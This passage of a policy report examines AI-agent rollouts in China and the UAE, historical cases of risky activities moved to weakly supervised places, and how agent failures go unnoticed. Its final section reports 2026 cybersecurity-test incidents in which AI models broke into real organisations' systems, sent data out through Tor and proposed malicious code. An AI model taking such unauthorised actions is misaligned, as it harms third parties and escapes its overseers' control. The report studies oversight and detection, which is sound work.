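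The authorities can make platforms act. On 26 June Shanghai's internet office announced that it had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant agents. MiniMax, one of the developers involved, was taking down agents that helped people gamble on sport. Other agents on Chinese platforms impersonated official bodies, engaged in vulgar role-play or collected personal data without permission.

Most of these violations are fairly easy to see, though. An inspector can recognise a gambling agent from its description, but not an agent that wrongly refuses a few refunds. The Shanghai removals show that officials can compel changes, but are much weaker evidence that officials could find less visible faults.

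### Do two fifths of Chinese firms use agents?

The most direct figures on adoption come from a survey by Shaqiu, a Chinese research organisation. It found that 17.3% of Chinese enterprises used agents at the end of 2024 and 40.3% did in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). This would put China well past the one-fifth threshold used earlier to illustrate mass deployment. If the share rose steadily, it passed one fifth around March 2025.

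That date is suspiciously early, because at the end of 2024 OpenAI had not yet released Operator and programmers had only just started publishing the standard tools that Stein later counted. To find more than a sixth of Chinese firms using agents by then, Shaqiu must have used a broad definition, surveyed unusually advanced firms, or both. A survey of large technology and finance companies would give a very different result from one that included small restaurants.

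Xinhua's examples show how much the word "agent" can cover. At a factory in Nanjing, the telecoms company ZTE uses systems that are clearly agents in the sense used here. More than 80 of them decide which box goes to which point on the production line. At night, another uses the next day's orders to have materials moved closer to where workers will need them. ZTE says this has cut the distance travelled to collect materials from over 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000.

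The dairy company Mengniu has a tool that suggests a diagnosis for a sick cow after farm workers answer questions about the animal. The tool has reportedly cut the time needed to assess a case from about a day and a half to two hours, but a person still decides how to treat the cow.

The trend may be more reliable than the level, provided that Shaqiu asked similar firms the same question each time. A rise of 23 percentage points in about a year and a half is fast. If only half of the firms in the latest figure used agents routinely, the share would still be about 20%, at the threshold. China could therefore be one of the first countries to reach mass deployment, though no comparable survey of American firms is available to determine which country would get there first.

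The government's contribution to the rise is harder to measure. Adoption was growing before AI Plus, and the two survey dates fall on either side of it, so they can't show whether growth sped up afterwards. The United States, which had no national target, had more copies of OpenClaw per worker than China. Cheaper and better Chinese models would probably have encouraged firms to try agents anyway.

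Organisations can also use agents without trusting them with important work. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Xinhua that agents were not reliable enough for long tasks, which kept them out of many core operations, and that security risks were holding back large-scale deployment. A KPMG survey cited in the same article found that 88% of organisations were building agents into their systems, but only 24% reported a return on investment across several uses of AI.

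### Half a government in two years

The Emirati programme is easier to attribute to the government because the government is the customer. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50% of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Computer Weekly reported that the sheikh called AI a future "executive partner" that would analyse, decide and execute.

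The UAE government will assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI, according to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026), so they have a strong incentive to hurry. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 permit renewals a month and wrongly rejects 1% of them. A ministry that measures speed will record 10,000 quick decisions, but its results will include the 100 wrong rejections only if somebody also counts mistakes.

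On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy, described in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. Besides the 50% target, the government wants to train 80,000 federal employees and at least halve the time its operations take. It also wants to improve the "quality and accuracy" of its work by 90%.

The accuracy target is hard to interpret. An office that already gets 95% of cases right can't become 90% more accurate. It could reduce its errors by 90%, from 5% of cases to 0.5%, but it could only prove this if it had measured its error rate before it started using agents.

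The wording of the main target has also softened. An official review in May still included autonomous execution and decision-making, and Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the phrase. The November strategy refers to models "supported by" agents. If an agent gathers a person's documents and a civil servant makes the decision, the service could count towards the November target but would hardly fit the April one. The change may be unintentional, but it makes the target much easier to reach.

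The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build, run and exchange agents. A "National AI Gateway" will give these bodies a single secure point of access, and the government wants at least 90% of its agents and models to run on its own secure infrastructure. Two days later, the government named the first 17 partners, a mix of Emirati and foreign companies, according to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*.

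FedAI could make supervision much easier. The minister in Dakar had trouble finding out who could see citizens' data inside a foreign company's system. If the gateway keeps records of what every federal agent has done, an Emirati official with permission to read them could look them up in one place, without asking a company abroad. But a fault or break-in at a shared gateway could affect many services at once.

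### What is running so far

Very little of this has reached the public. The table shows the main promises and what the government had reported by early December 2026.

| | Promise | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in 50% of federal operations | April 2028 | First phase surveyed and ranked services; second phase is to bring in agents |
| FedAI | At least 90% of agents on secure government infrastructure | Approved in November, with 17 partners |
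| Mira, an assistant for all government services | First services from March 2027, all by the end of 2027 | Unveiled in November, not yet open |
| Dubai's own programme | No share or date given | Assessing hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies in October |

The first row comes from TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*, published in September, and the last from The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). In August, more than 100 federal officials were still attending a workshop to launch the strategy and policy part of the project (ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). Some ministries may already use agents internally, but the government hasn't published a count. The OECD's AI incidents monitor lists the plan as a hazard because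 it could lead to harm but nobody has reported any (*UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI*, 2026).

Mira will be the real test. According to Saseendran's *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, people will describe what they need in their own language, and Mira will work out which department is responsible, collect the information the government already holds, prepare the documents and process the request. The first services will include residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. These are important services, since a foreign worker who loses a residence permit can also lose a job and a home. If Mira opens on schedule and people use it, the Emirates could reach mass deployment in public services by the end of 2027.

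### Who checks the agents, and how could a resident appeal?

The government made its April pledge before it had a law to govern it, but in December 2026, with Mira yet to arrive, the Cabinet issued a decree-law on AI in federal bodies. Al Amir describes it in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. It is the fullest account of the government's safeguards. Officials had previously relied more on slogans such as "Human leads, AI enables".

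A nurse from India might apply through Mira to renew her residence permit and be refused because an agent misread the end date of her employment contract. Under the decree-law, the department must already have assessed the agent's risks and arranged human oversight to match them. It must tell her if AI played a substantive part in preparing the decision. She can then lodge a grievance, object, challenge the decision or ask for a review.

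Those are real protections, and many governments that use AI offer less. But she would have to use existing appeal procedures, because Al Amir describes no new body for complaints about AI. The department has to tell her that AI was involved, but she might still not learn that it misread a date. And someone whose right to stay depends on the government may hesitate to challenge it.

The law also bars AI from exercising discretion, though it may analyse cases and make recommendations. An agent can establish whether the nurse's contract has expired, which is a matter of fact, but a person has to decide whether her being in hospital excuses a late application. On paper, this considerably limits the "autonomous decision-making" of the April pledge, but in practice an official who accepts every recommendation leaves the decision to the agent.

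The decree-law covers federal bodies only, so it presumably doesn't apply to the departments of Dubai's own government.

For auditing, the federal bodies assess and classify the risks of their own systems, and the Cabinet writes the detailed regulations. The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, created in June, develops legislation and governance rules and also coordinates policies that support the adoption of agents. According to Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, it reports to the Cabinet, is headed by the minister for AI, and has absorbed the Emirates Data Office. The minister of cabinet affairs chairs the committee that carries out the agent programme, and a deputy prime minister oversees it.

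None of these arrangements includes an auditor from outside the government, so the people best placed to discover that Mira was failing would answer to those who promised it would succeed.

### Able to supervise, but slow to be contradicted

Neither China nor the Emirates resembles the hypothetical Southland, which had almost no supervisors. China issued safety advice within weeks of the OpenClaw rush and can remove thousands of agents from its platforms. The Emirates scored poorly on Oxford Insights' measure of resilience, but that score predates the new authority, the decree-law and FedAI. Both countries have little independent scrutiny, but that is separate from capacity.

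The lack of scrutiny probably matters more in the Emirates, where the government is deploying the agents itself, than in China, where most of the known deployers are companies. If one of ZTE's agents sends a box to the wrong place, ZTE loses money and so has good reason to fix the problem. If a shop's agent cheats customers, a regulator can punish the shop without admitting any fault, although an official with a 70% target to meet may not look for violations. China will become more like the Emirates as its officials use agents for permits, tenders and public security, as planned under AI Plus.

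Both governments have reasons to be careful. Sheikh Mohammed has put his name to Mira, and a public breakdown would embarrass him. The Chinese leadership cares strongly about control, and kept OpenClaw away from its own offices first. These motives are most effective against failures that everyone can see, and less effective when an agent wrongly turns people away one at a time. A newspaper or an independent auditor might connect such cases. Xinhua's article on Chinese agents discusses unreliability and security fairly openly in general terms, but every company it names is a success.

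The original worry therefore only partly fits these countries. An inability to supervise agents is not why they are adopting them, and nothing suggests that developers chose these countries for weak oversight. But the Emirati case shows that a government can commit to agents on a large scale before settling how people can contest the agents' decisions. A democracy could do the same, though its opposition parties and press would have more ways to slow it down.

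China's push may also bring agents to countries with much less capacity to oversee them. AI Plus includes a promise to help countries in the Global South build up their AI, and CFR reports that Chinese models can cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones. A government with few supervisors could have Chinese agents running in its ministries within months, but it would have no equivalent of the Cyberspace Administration to take them down.

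## What happened when risky activities moved abroad before?

Companies took risky activities to places with few supervisors long before AI agents existed. Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children in northern Nigeria, waste traders shipped toxic barrels to a Nigerian fishing village, and Uber moved its self-driving cars from California to Arizona after a permit dispute. People died in all three cases. Mobile money in Kenya and medical drones in Rwanda went largely well, although both started before either country had rules designed for them. In Kenya, at least, officials received information about the service before anything could go badly wrong.

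### A drug trial in Kano

In March and April 1996, during an epidemic of bacterial meningitis, the American drug company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic called Trovan on about 200 children at a hospital in Kano. Half of them received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, the standard treatment. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the other, according to *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?*

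The epidemic was one reason for Pfizer to go to Kano, because a trial needs many patients at once. Speed was another reason. *Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials* notes that Pfizer organised the trial in six weeks, while planning it in the United States would have taken about a year or longer. Nigeria had set up a research ethics committee in the 1980s, but *Content development footprints for the establishment of a National Bioethics Committee* describes it as dormant.

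The one US safeguard was that the FDA, the country's drug regulator, would let Pfizer export Trovan only if the Nigerian government requested it in a letter. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* reports that the families who later sued Pfizer said the government wrote the letter and also provided two hospital wards and local staff. The safeguard therefore relied on the judgement of a government whose own ethics committee wasn't working.

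The families alleged that nobody told them their children were in an experiment, or that Doctors Without Borders was giving the standard treatment for free on the same hospital grounds. They also alleged that Pfizer gave the comparison group a third of the recommended dose to make Trovan look better, and that its team left after two weeks without arranging follow-up. Pfizer replied that it had the government's approval and the parents' consent. It blamed the deaths on the epidemic and put the survival rate on Trovan at 94.4%, Courthouse News reported. Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009) adds that thousands of adults had taken the drug in earlier tests. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided who was right.

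The death counts are also inconclusive. With about 100 children in each group, the true death rate on Trovan could have been anywhere from five percentage points higher than on ceftriaxone to seven points lower. If Pfizer did give the comparison group too little ceftriaxone, the comparison is even less reliable. Parents could not have spotted a problem, because meningitis often kills children and each death looked like a result of the disease.

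The trial became a public scandal only in 2000, when The Washington Post published an investigation. Nigeria's health minister then appointed a panel of medical experts, which interviewed at least 26 people. Pfizer had told the authorities that a Nigerian doctor directed the trial, but the panel found that researchers from the company's American office had controlled it (Deseret News, reprinting the Post). The panel called the experiment an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug", but its report stayed secret until the Post saw a copy in 2006, ten years after the trial.

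Compensation took even longer. A New York court dismissed the families' lawsuits, but an appeals court revived them in 2009, ruling that international law forbids medical experiments without consent. That year Pfizer settled with the Nigerian authorities for $75 million, including a $35 million trust fund for the children. More than 500 people made claims, so the fund's board used DNA tests to find out who had taken part. The first four families received $175,000 each, 15 years after the drug trial, according to the BBC's *Pfizer*. The settlement of the American lawsuits drew on the same fund and allowed up to $175,000 per child, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

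The trial also harmed children who had no part in it. *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'* (Archibong and Annan, 2023) found that Muslim mothers in Nigeria had fewer routine vaccinations given to children born after the news broke. The exposure of a hidden failure had made people distrust vaccines that worked. An article for Brookings puts the potential cost of treating the resulting illnesses at more than $94 million, which exceeds Pfizer's whole settlement.

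Nigeria set up a new national ethics committee in 2007, eleven years after the trial, but the country still has little capacity for ethics review. *Developing a master of science in health research ethics program* reports that northern Nigeria has more than 30 research institutions but few ethics committees, and that reviews take many months to a year. In another epidemic, researchers would again be tempted to bypass ethics review.

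### Barrels labelled as fertiliser

Hazardous waste moved abroad mainly because disposing of it at home had become expensive. Industrialised countries tightened their environmental rules in the 1970s and 1980s, and shipping a barrel to Africa could cost far less than treating it in Europe. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, some of this trade was legal, but traders got much of the waste in with bribes or false labels. In 1986 the cargo ship Khian Sea set out to find somewhere to leave 14,000 tons of incinerator ash containing lead and cadmium, and it left part of the ash in Haiti.

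Around 1988, a shipment from Italy arrived in Koko, a small fishing village in southern Nigeria. The shippers said it was fertiliser for local farmers, but it was toxic waste. The Nigerian Tribune reported more than 2,000 barrels, though other accounts give 8,000. Nobody discovered this until the barrels had leaked and residents had fallen ill or died. After press coverage and protests from the Nigerian government, Italy had to take the waste back at its own expense.

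The international response was fast for a treaty. Governments adopted the Basel Convention in March 1989 and it came into force in May 1992, according to the Basel Convention's *Text of the Convention*. Under the convention, a country must describe a hazardous waste shipment to the receiving country and get its written consent before exporting it. If a shipment is illegal because of the exporter, the exporting country must take it back.

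Consent protects people only if the importing government has the expertise to identify dangerous waste and wants to refuse it. In 1995 the parties therefore agreed to ban EU and OECD countries and Liechtenstein from exporting hazardous waste to any country outside that group. According to a clause they added to the treaty, reproduced on the United Nations site InforMEA, waste sent to developing countries has a high risk of being poorly managed. The ban leaves most of the enforcement to exporting countries, which have more inspectors.

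The ban on exporting hazardous waste to developing countries took 24 years to collect enough ratifications. It became law on 5 December 2019, after 98 countries had ratified it, according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Global ban on exporting hazardous waste to developing countries becomes law* (2019). It isn't clear that the ban has achieved much. The economists Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson compared waste shipments before and after countries ratified the Basel Convention or the ban, and in 2014 reported almost no evidence of a reduction. The ban wasn't yet in force internationally, but the EU already applied it. The parties have also had to extend the rules to plastic waste in 2021 and electronic waste in 2025, EBSCO reports.

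### Uber takes its cars to Arizona

California has required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014. A company has to train its operators, test in controlled conditions first, and report crashes and each time the automated system disengages. In December 2016 Uber put its cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they didn't need one because a person was always monitoring them. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them.

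Uber's self-driving car testing in Arizona is a plainer case of regulatory arbitrage than any of the AI launches described earlier, and it took place inside one of the world's richest countries. Uber didn't have to apply for anything. Arizona required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct it if necessary. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the oversight committee the governor set up in 2015 met only twice, and that investigators learned the state had never asked the self-driving car companies for safety information.

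On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's data and video. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

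| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, then later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent but does not make an emergency stop |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 miles an hour |

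Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in such an emergency rather than brake hard itself. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported. The remaining operator had more to do, and nobody sat next to her to notice that she wasn't watching the road. A camera recorded her, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked the recordings.

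The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, "insufficient oversight" by Arizona's transport department, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the operator, who had the least control over how Uber ran its tests. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, the only criminal sentence in the case.

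Eight days after the crash, the governor suspended Uber's testing in Arizona. But by November 2019 the state hadn't changed its rules, and any other company could test with one operator, as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, wrote new guidance the summer after the crash, asking for either two operators or enhanced training at speeds above 25 miles an hour. When Uber resumed testing there that December, it used two operators.

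California's rules might not have saved Herzberg. The NTSB's account of them doesn't mention a second operator, and the NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules worked. Still, applying for a permit would have made Uber describe its training and testing to someone who could ask questions. The rules didn't drive the industry away, either. By January 2019, California had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car.

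### Mobile money in Kenya

M-Pesa lets people send money by mobile phone. A customer gives cash to a shopkeeper, receives the same amount as electronic money, and sends it to someone who can collect cash from another shop. The British phone company Vodafone developed the service with help from a UK government grant, and its Kenyan associate Safaricom launched it in March 2007.

Kenya appealed to Vodafone because many people there needed a better way to send money. Only 19% had bank accounts in 2006, and most city workers who sent money to relatives in the countryside sent it with a friend or on a bus. The law on mobile money was also unclear, but Safaricom seems to have seen this as a risk rather than an attraction, since it pressed the Central Bank of Kenya for written approval.

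According to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study prepared with the central bank, Safaricom approached the bank in August 2006, seven months before M-Pesa's launch. The bank's lawyer concluded that M-Pesa was not a banking business because customers kept control of their money, Safaricom couldn't lend it out, and nobody received interest. The bank therefore had no clear power to regulate M-Pesa, though it had something Safaricom wanted.

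In February 2007 Kenya's central bank sent Safaricom a "letter of no objection" with conditions. Safaricom had to protect customers from fraud and loss, guard against money laundering and keep records that officials could inspect. It sent the central bank monthly usage figures and asked for approval before each expansion. Two other safeguards limited the potential damage from a failure. Customers' money sat in a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom couldn't spend it, and no customer could send more than about $450 in one transaction or $650 in a day.

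No large failure followed, but the central bank had to defend its decision. Commercial banks complained that Safaricom was doing their work without their regulatory burden, and in December 2008 the finance minister demanded an audit. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he told reporters. The central bank could answer quickly because it already had almost two years of records and a new survey of more than 3,000 customers. Over 80% of them were happy with the service, while some complained about shops running out of cash or about attempted fraud.

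The survey also found that 21% of users were storing money in M-Pesa, which made it look more like a bank than the lawyer had assumed. The central bank therefore checked how long money stayed in the accounts, and found that only 1.6% had been inactive for more than 30 days. Its regular supervision then included this check and a review of how Safaricom handled complaints.

Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that reviewed M-Pesa's technical security, had also developed its software, so it was partly checking its own work. The central bank may have been lucky that the work was good. The bank also considered what would happen if the next applicant lacked Safaricom's standing, and it made Zain, a rival phone company, wait until it met the same requirements. Parliament passed a law on payment systems in 2011, four years after M-Pesa's launch.

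The benefits were large. CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for the poor, reports that M-Pesa had more than 9.5 million customers after three years, in a country with 8.4 million bank accounts. The share of Kenyans with access to formal financial services rose from 26.7% in 2006 to over 75% in 2016, according to Ndung'u, who governed the central bank for most of that period. Part of that rise comes from counting money transfers as a formal service.

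A better test is whether people became less poor. In a 2016 article in *Science*, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared Kenyan households whose access to M-Pesa shops had improved by different amounts. They estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. Other researchers have criticised the estimate, partly because it gives little information about people who lost business or fell into debt.

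### Blood by drone in Rwanda

Zipline, an American company, started delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016. Its small drones fly from a distribution centre and drop each package by parachute. Blood spoils quickly and Rwanda's hilly roads are slow, so hospitals used to choose between keeping stocks that might expire and waiting hours for an emergency delivery.

Here too, rules were part of what attracted Zipline to Rwanda. American regulations at the time generally kept commercial drones within sight of their operators, which would have made the service useless. Rwanda's government was willing to allow longer flights, but its civil aviation authority had to authorise them. The government was also the customer, so it would notice if the blood didn't arrive. Rwanda later adopted rules that specify how safe a drone operation must be and leave the operator to show how it will meet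 that standard.

Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues evaluated the service in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022, using 12,733 deliveries to 20 health facilities. An average delivery took about 50 minutes, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road. The number of blood units that expired at hospitals fell by about seven a month, a 67% reduction after a year. The study didn't measure whether fewer patients died or whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

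Rwanda's government paid for Zipline's deliveries, so it bore much of the financial risk of going first. Americans later benefited from that experience when Zipline began delivering medical supplies for a hospital network in North Carolina in 2020, more than three years after its first flights in Rwanda.

### Who knew what, and when

Laxer rules or faster approval probably helped attract four of the five activities, with M-Pesa the likely exception, so regulatory appeal alone doesn't explain which ones went badly. The information officials had at the start explains the outcomes better.

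| | What officials had at the start | How problems became known | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kano trial | A request for help, with no working ethics committee to review it | A newspaper, four years later | New ethics committee after 11 years |
| Waste in Koko | A false description of the cargo | Barrels leaked and people fell ill | Treaty in force after about four years, export ban after 31 |
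| Uber in Tempe | No safety data | A death on a public road | Uber suspended after eight days, but no new state testing rules by late 2019 |
| M-Pesa | A technical review and a detailed plan, then monthly figures | A survey and complaints from rivals | Closer supervision within months and a law after four years |
| Zipline | An application to fly and a government contract | Delivery records | Broader drone rules |

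Five famous cases can't show how often such ventures fail. People remember Kano because children died and M-Pesa because it succeeded, while most drug trials and payment services attract no attention. Kenya's central bank and Rwanda's aviation authority may also have been unusually capable parts of their governments. That is somewhat encouraging, because a few competent officials in the right office were enough to supervise one company, and neither country had to fix its whole administration first.

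The Tempe crash shows that a rich country can have capable national investigators even where local oversight is weak. Arizona's oversight was about as weak as it could be, yet federal investigators had the car's data, understood it and published their findings within two years. Nigeria's panel also investigated competently, but its government kept the report secret. If a bank's AI agent misfired in a weakly supervised American state, a federal agency might still find out why. Many countries have no other agency to investigate if the first regulator can't.

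### What is different about agents

Agents' failures will usually be harder to recognize than the leaking barrels in Koko or the accident in Tempe. A wrongly refused loan looks like an ordinary refusal, just as the deaths in Kano looked like ordinary meningitis deaths. The Kenyan central bank's approach suits such failures better than waiting for an accident. A regulator could require a lender to report every month how many applicants its agent refused and how many of those decisions people later reversed.

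The biggest difference between AI agents and these earlier cases is that agents can be copied easily. Pfizer needed doctors and a hospital for its 200 patients, and Uber had about 40 cars in Tempe. Even M-Pesa had to recruit shops before it could grow. Its customers increased from 175,000 in June 2007 to four million in September 2008, doubling roughly every three months, fast enough to alarm the finance minister. A developer could offer an agent to a thousand banks in fifty countries on the same day. If each bank handled 100 loan applications a day and the agent wrongly refused one in 200, it would turn away 500 people a day in total but only ten in an average country, so the harm would not look large to any one regulator.

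However, an AI agent's developer can fix every copy it controls. Nigeria could not undo the trial, and Italy needed ships to retrieve its barrels. Uber reported that a version of its software from six months after the crash would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, and it could install that improvement in all its cars. A developer could likewise correct its agents in Lagos and London at the same time. This doesn't apply to open-weight models. Even where it does apply, somebody has to tell the developer about the problem, and the correction doesn't bring back money that an agent has already paid out.

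The order of deployment therefore matters. Trovan fell out of use because of harm to patients in rich countries. The FDA approved it for American adults in 1997 and severely restricted it in 1999, after doctors reported liver damage and deaths. This was a year before the Kano trial became widely known. If well-supervised countries use an agent first, their complaints and lawsuits can expose faults that the developer then corrects everywhere. Poorly supervised countries lose that warning if they go first. Even if they go later, it won't cover faults that appear only in local conditions, such as an unfamiliar language or kind of payslip.

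Agents also need no local site. Nigerian officials could have inspected the hospital in Kano or the barrels in Koko, though they didn't do so in time. With a foreign agent, they may have nothing to inspect except its decisions. The Basel approach of making the exporting country responsible might help, but it relies on customs officers being able to stop a shipment, and there is no shipment when a shop in Lagos subscribes to an agent in California. The FDA's letter also shows that an exporting country can ask for the receiving government's consent without learning whether anyone there has examined the product.

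However, there is often a local deployer that a regulator can work through, as Kenya's central bank did with Safaricom. The central bank could make demands because Safaricom was a large Kenyan company that wanted to stay on good terms with it. A regulator could similarly cap the loans that a bank's AI agent may approve alone, require the bank to keep records, and make it get the regulator's approval before giving the agent new tasks. This would be much harder with ten thousand small shops that each subscribe to a foreign refund agent and have neither Safaricom's records nor its staff.

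Even if the bank cooperates, the approval could quickly go out of date. Safaricom asked before it let employers pay salaries through M-Pesa, so the central bank knew roughly what it was supervising. A developer may replace the model behind a loan agent overnight, even if the bank hasn't requested anything new. Last month's figures would then describe the old agent, and the regulator would need to know about the change before it could judge whether they still applied.

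## Would failures be noticed and recorded?

A developer can correct every copy of an agent that it hosts, but only if it learns that something is wrong. It often won't learn of ordinary mistakes in weakly supervised countries. The main public databases of AI failures rely on news reports, mostly in English, and few laws require anyone to report a failure. People harmed by an agent may not even know that a company used one. Few failures may therefore be recorded even in a country that has many.

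### From a wrong refusal to a database entry

Suppose a lender in Southland, the invented country with few supervisors, uses an agent that reads applicants' payslips. The agent mistakes one employer's weekly pay for monthly pay and refuses a bus driver who could easily afford the loan. Before anyone abroad can find a record of this, the driver has to realise that the refusal was wrong, blame the agent rather than his own credit history, and tell somebody who will write it down. That report then has to reach a shared database.

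*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar six-stage funnel, which separates keeping a record from disclosing it and ends with a check on whether the case fits the database's definition of an incident. The obstacles compound, so small disadvantages at each stage can produce a very large one overall.

The table below shows how, using two invented countries that each have 1,000 actual failures in a year. Northland has better supervision than Southland. Each probability applies only to the failures that passed the previous step.

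| | Northland: chance | Northland: failures left | Southland: chance | Southland: failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 0.8 | 800 | 0.5 | 500 |
| That person blames the agent | 0.5 | 400 | 0.2 | 100 |
| That person reports it | 0.25 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| The report enters a shared database | 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 1 |

Southland looks fifty times safer than Northland, although both countries have the same number of failures. A failure's chances of passing the four steps are 1.6, 2.5, 2.5 and 5 times as high in Northland as in Southland, and these differences combine to make the fiftyfold gap.

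One record is only an average. There is about a 37% chance that the database has no records from Southland (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A minister could then truthfully tell parliament that it contained no AI incidents from the country.

If people in Southland only became as good at noticing failures as people in Northland, the average would rise from 1 record to 1.6. If instead their reports reached the database as often as Northland's, it would rise to 5.

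Some failures are far more likely than others to be noticed and recorded. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include a fatal self-driving car crash, or an American chatbot's shocking reply that spreads online. At the other extreme, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

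### What the developer can see

If the lender's agent runs on the developer's computers, every payslip and decision passes through them, wherever the lender is based. The developer could spot the same misreading of payslips at forty lenders, even if each had received only two or three complaints.

The developer might not look at the records, though, and its contracts may restrict it from doing so. The records also show what the agent decided, but may not show whether the decision was right. The driver's employer could confirm his pay, but the developer has no reason to ask.

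When a developer examines how people use its product, it can learn things that nobody else could. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by that December, so that share would be about 1.3 million people a week.

Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figures with other data on chatbot use. They estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million American conversations in 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, had 12 matching entries for that year. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Google, for example, had not released comparable figures by May 2026. But even if the estimate were a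 hundred times too high, the database would have only a tiny fraction of the cases.

If the lender instead runs an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer will see at most that somebody downloaded the model.

| | Agent on the developer's computers | Open-weight model on the deployer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | The developer can see it, and so can the deployer if it keeps records | Only the deployer can see it, if it keeps records |
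| The same fault at many deployers | The developer can see it, if it looks and its contracts allow | Nobody can see it unless deployers compare notes |
| Whether a decision was right | The deployer or the person affected may find out | The deployer or the person affected may find out |
| Correcting the fault | The developer can update every copy | Each deployer has to install the correction |

If the lender keeps no records, even an inspector who visits its office will find only the decisions and whatever paperwork the applicants kept. Hosted agents aren't always easier to supervise, because a Southland inspector might get records from a local lender in a day and wait months for an answer from California. But forty lenders running the same open-weight model could each have the same fault without any of them knowing about the others.

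### Who found the 2026 testing incidents?

Finding a failure can require a deliberate search through many records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had just disclosed a similar incident, which prompted the search. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it examined 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

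The search was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to go through the records missed a set of them. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic, a leading developer with its own records and strong reasons to look, took about seven months to find it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) caught its incident sooner. On 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began, its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour, then reviewed 122 runs using automated scans and experts. In ten of the runs they found 19 unauthorised actions, some directed at real people. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the alert came from general security monitoring because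 the institute had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

An outsider also noticed part of this. One agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it.

Anthropic was in a position to find the failures because it had complete records of the tests and software to search them, and UK AISI because it had a security team and specialists on hand. A small hospital in Southland would probably have neither set of resources, though it might have an alert employee, which was enough to stop the malicious code. These were unusual tests with some safeguards off, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

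### Databases built from the news

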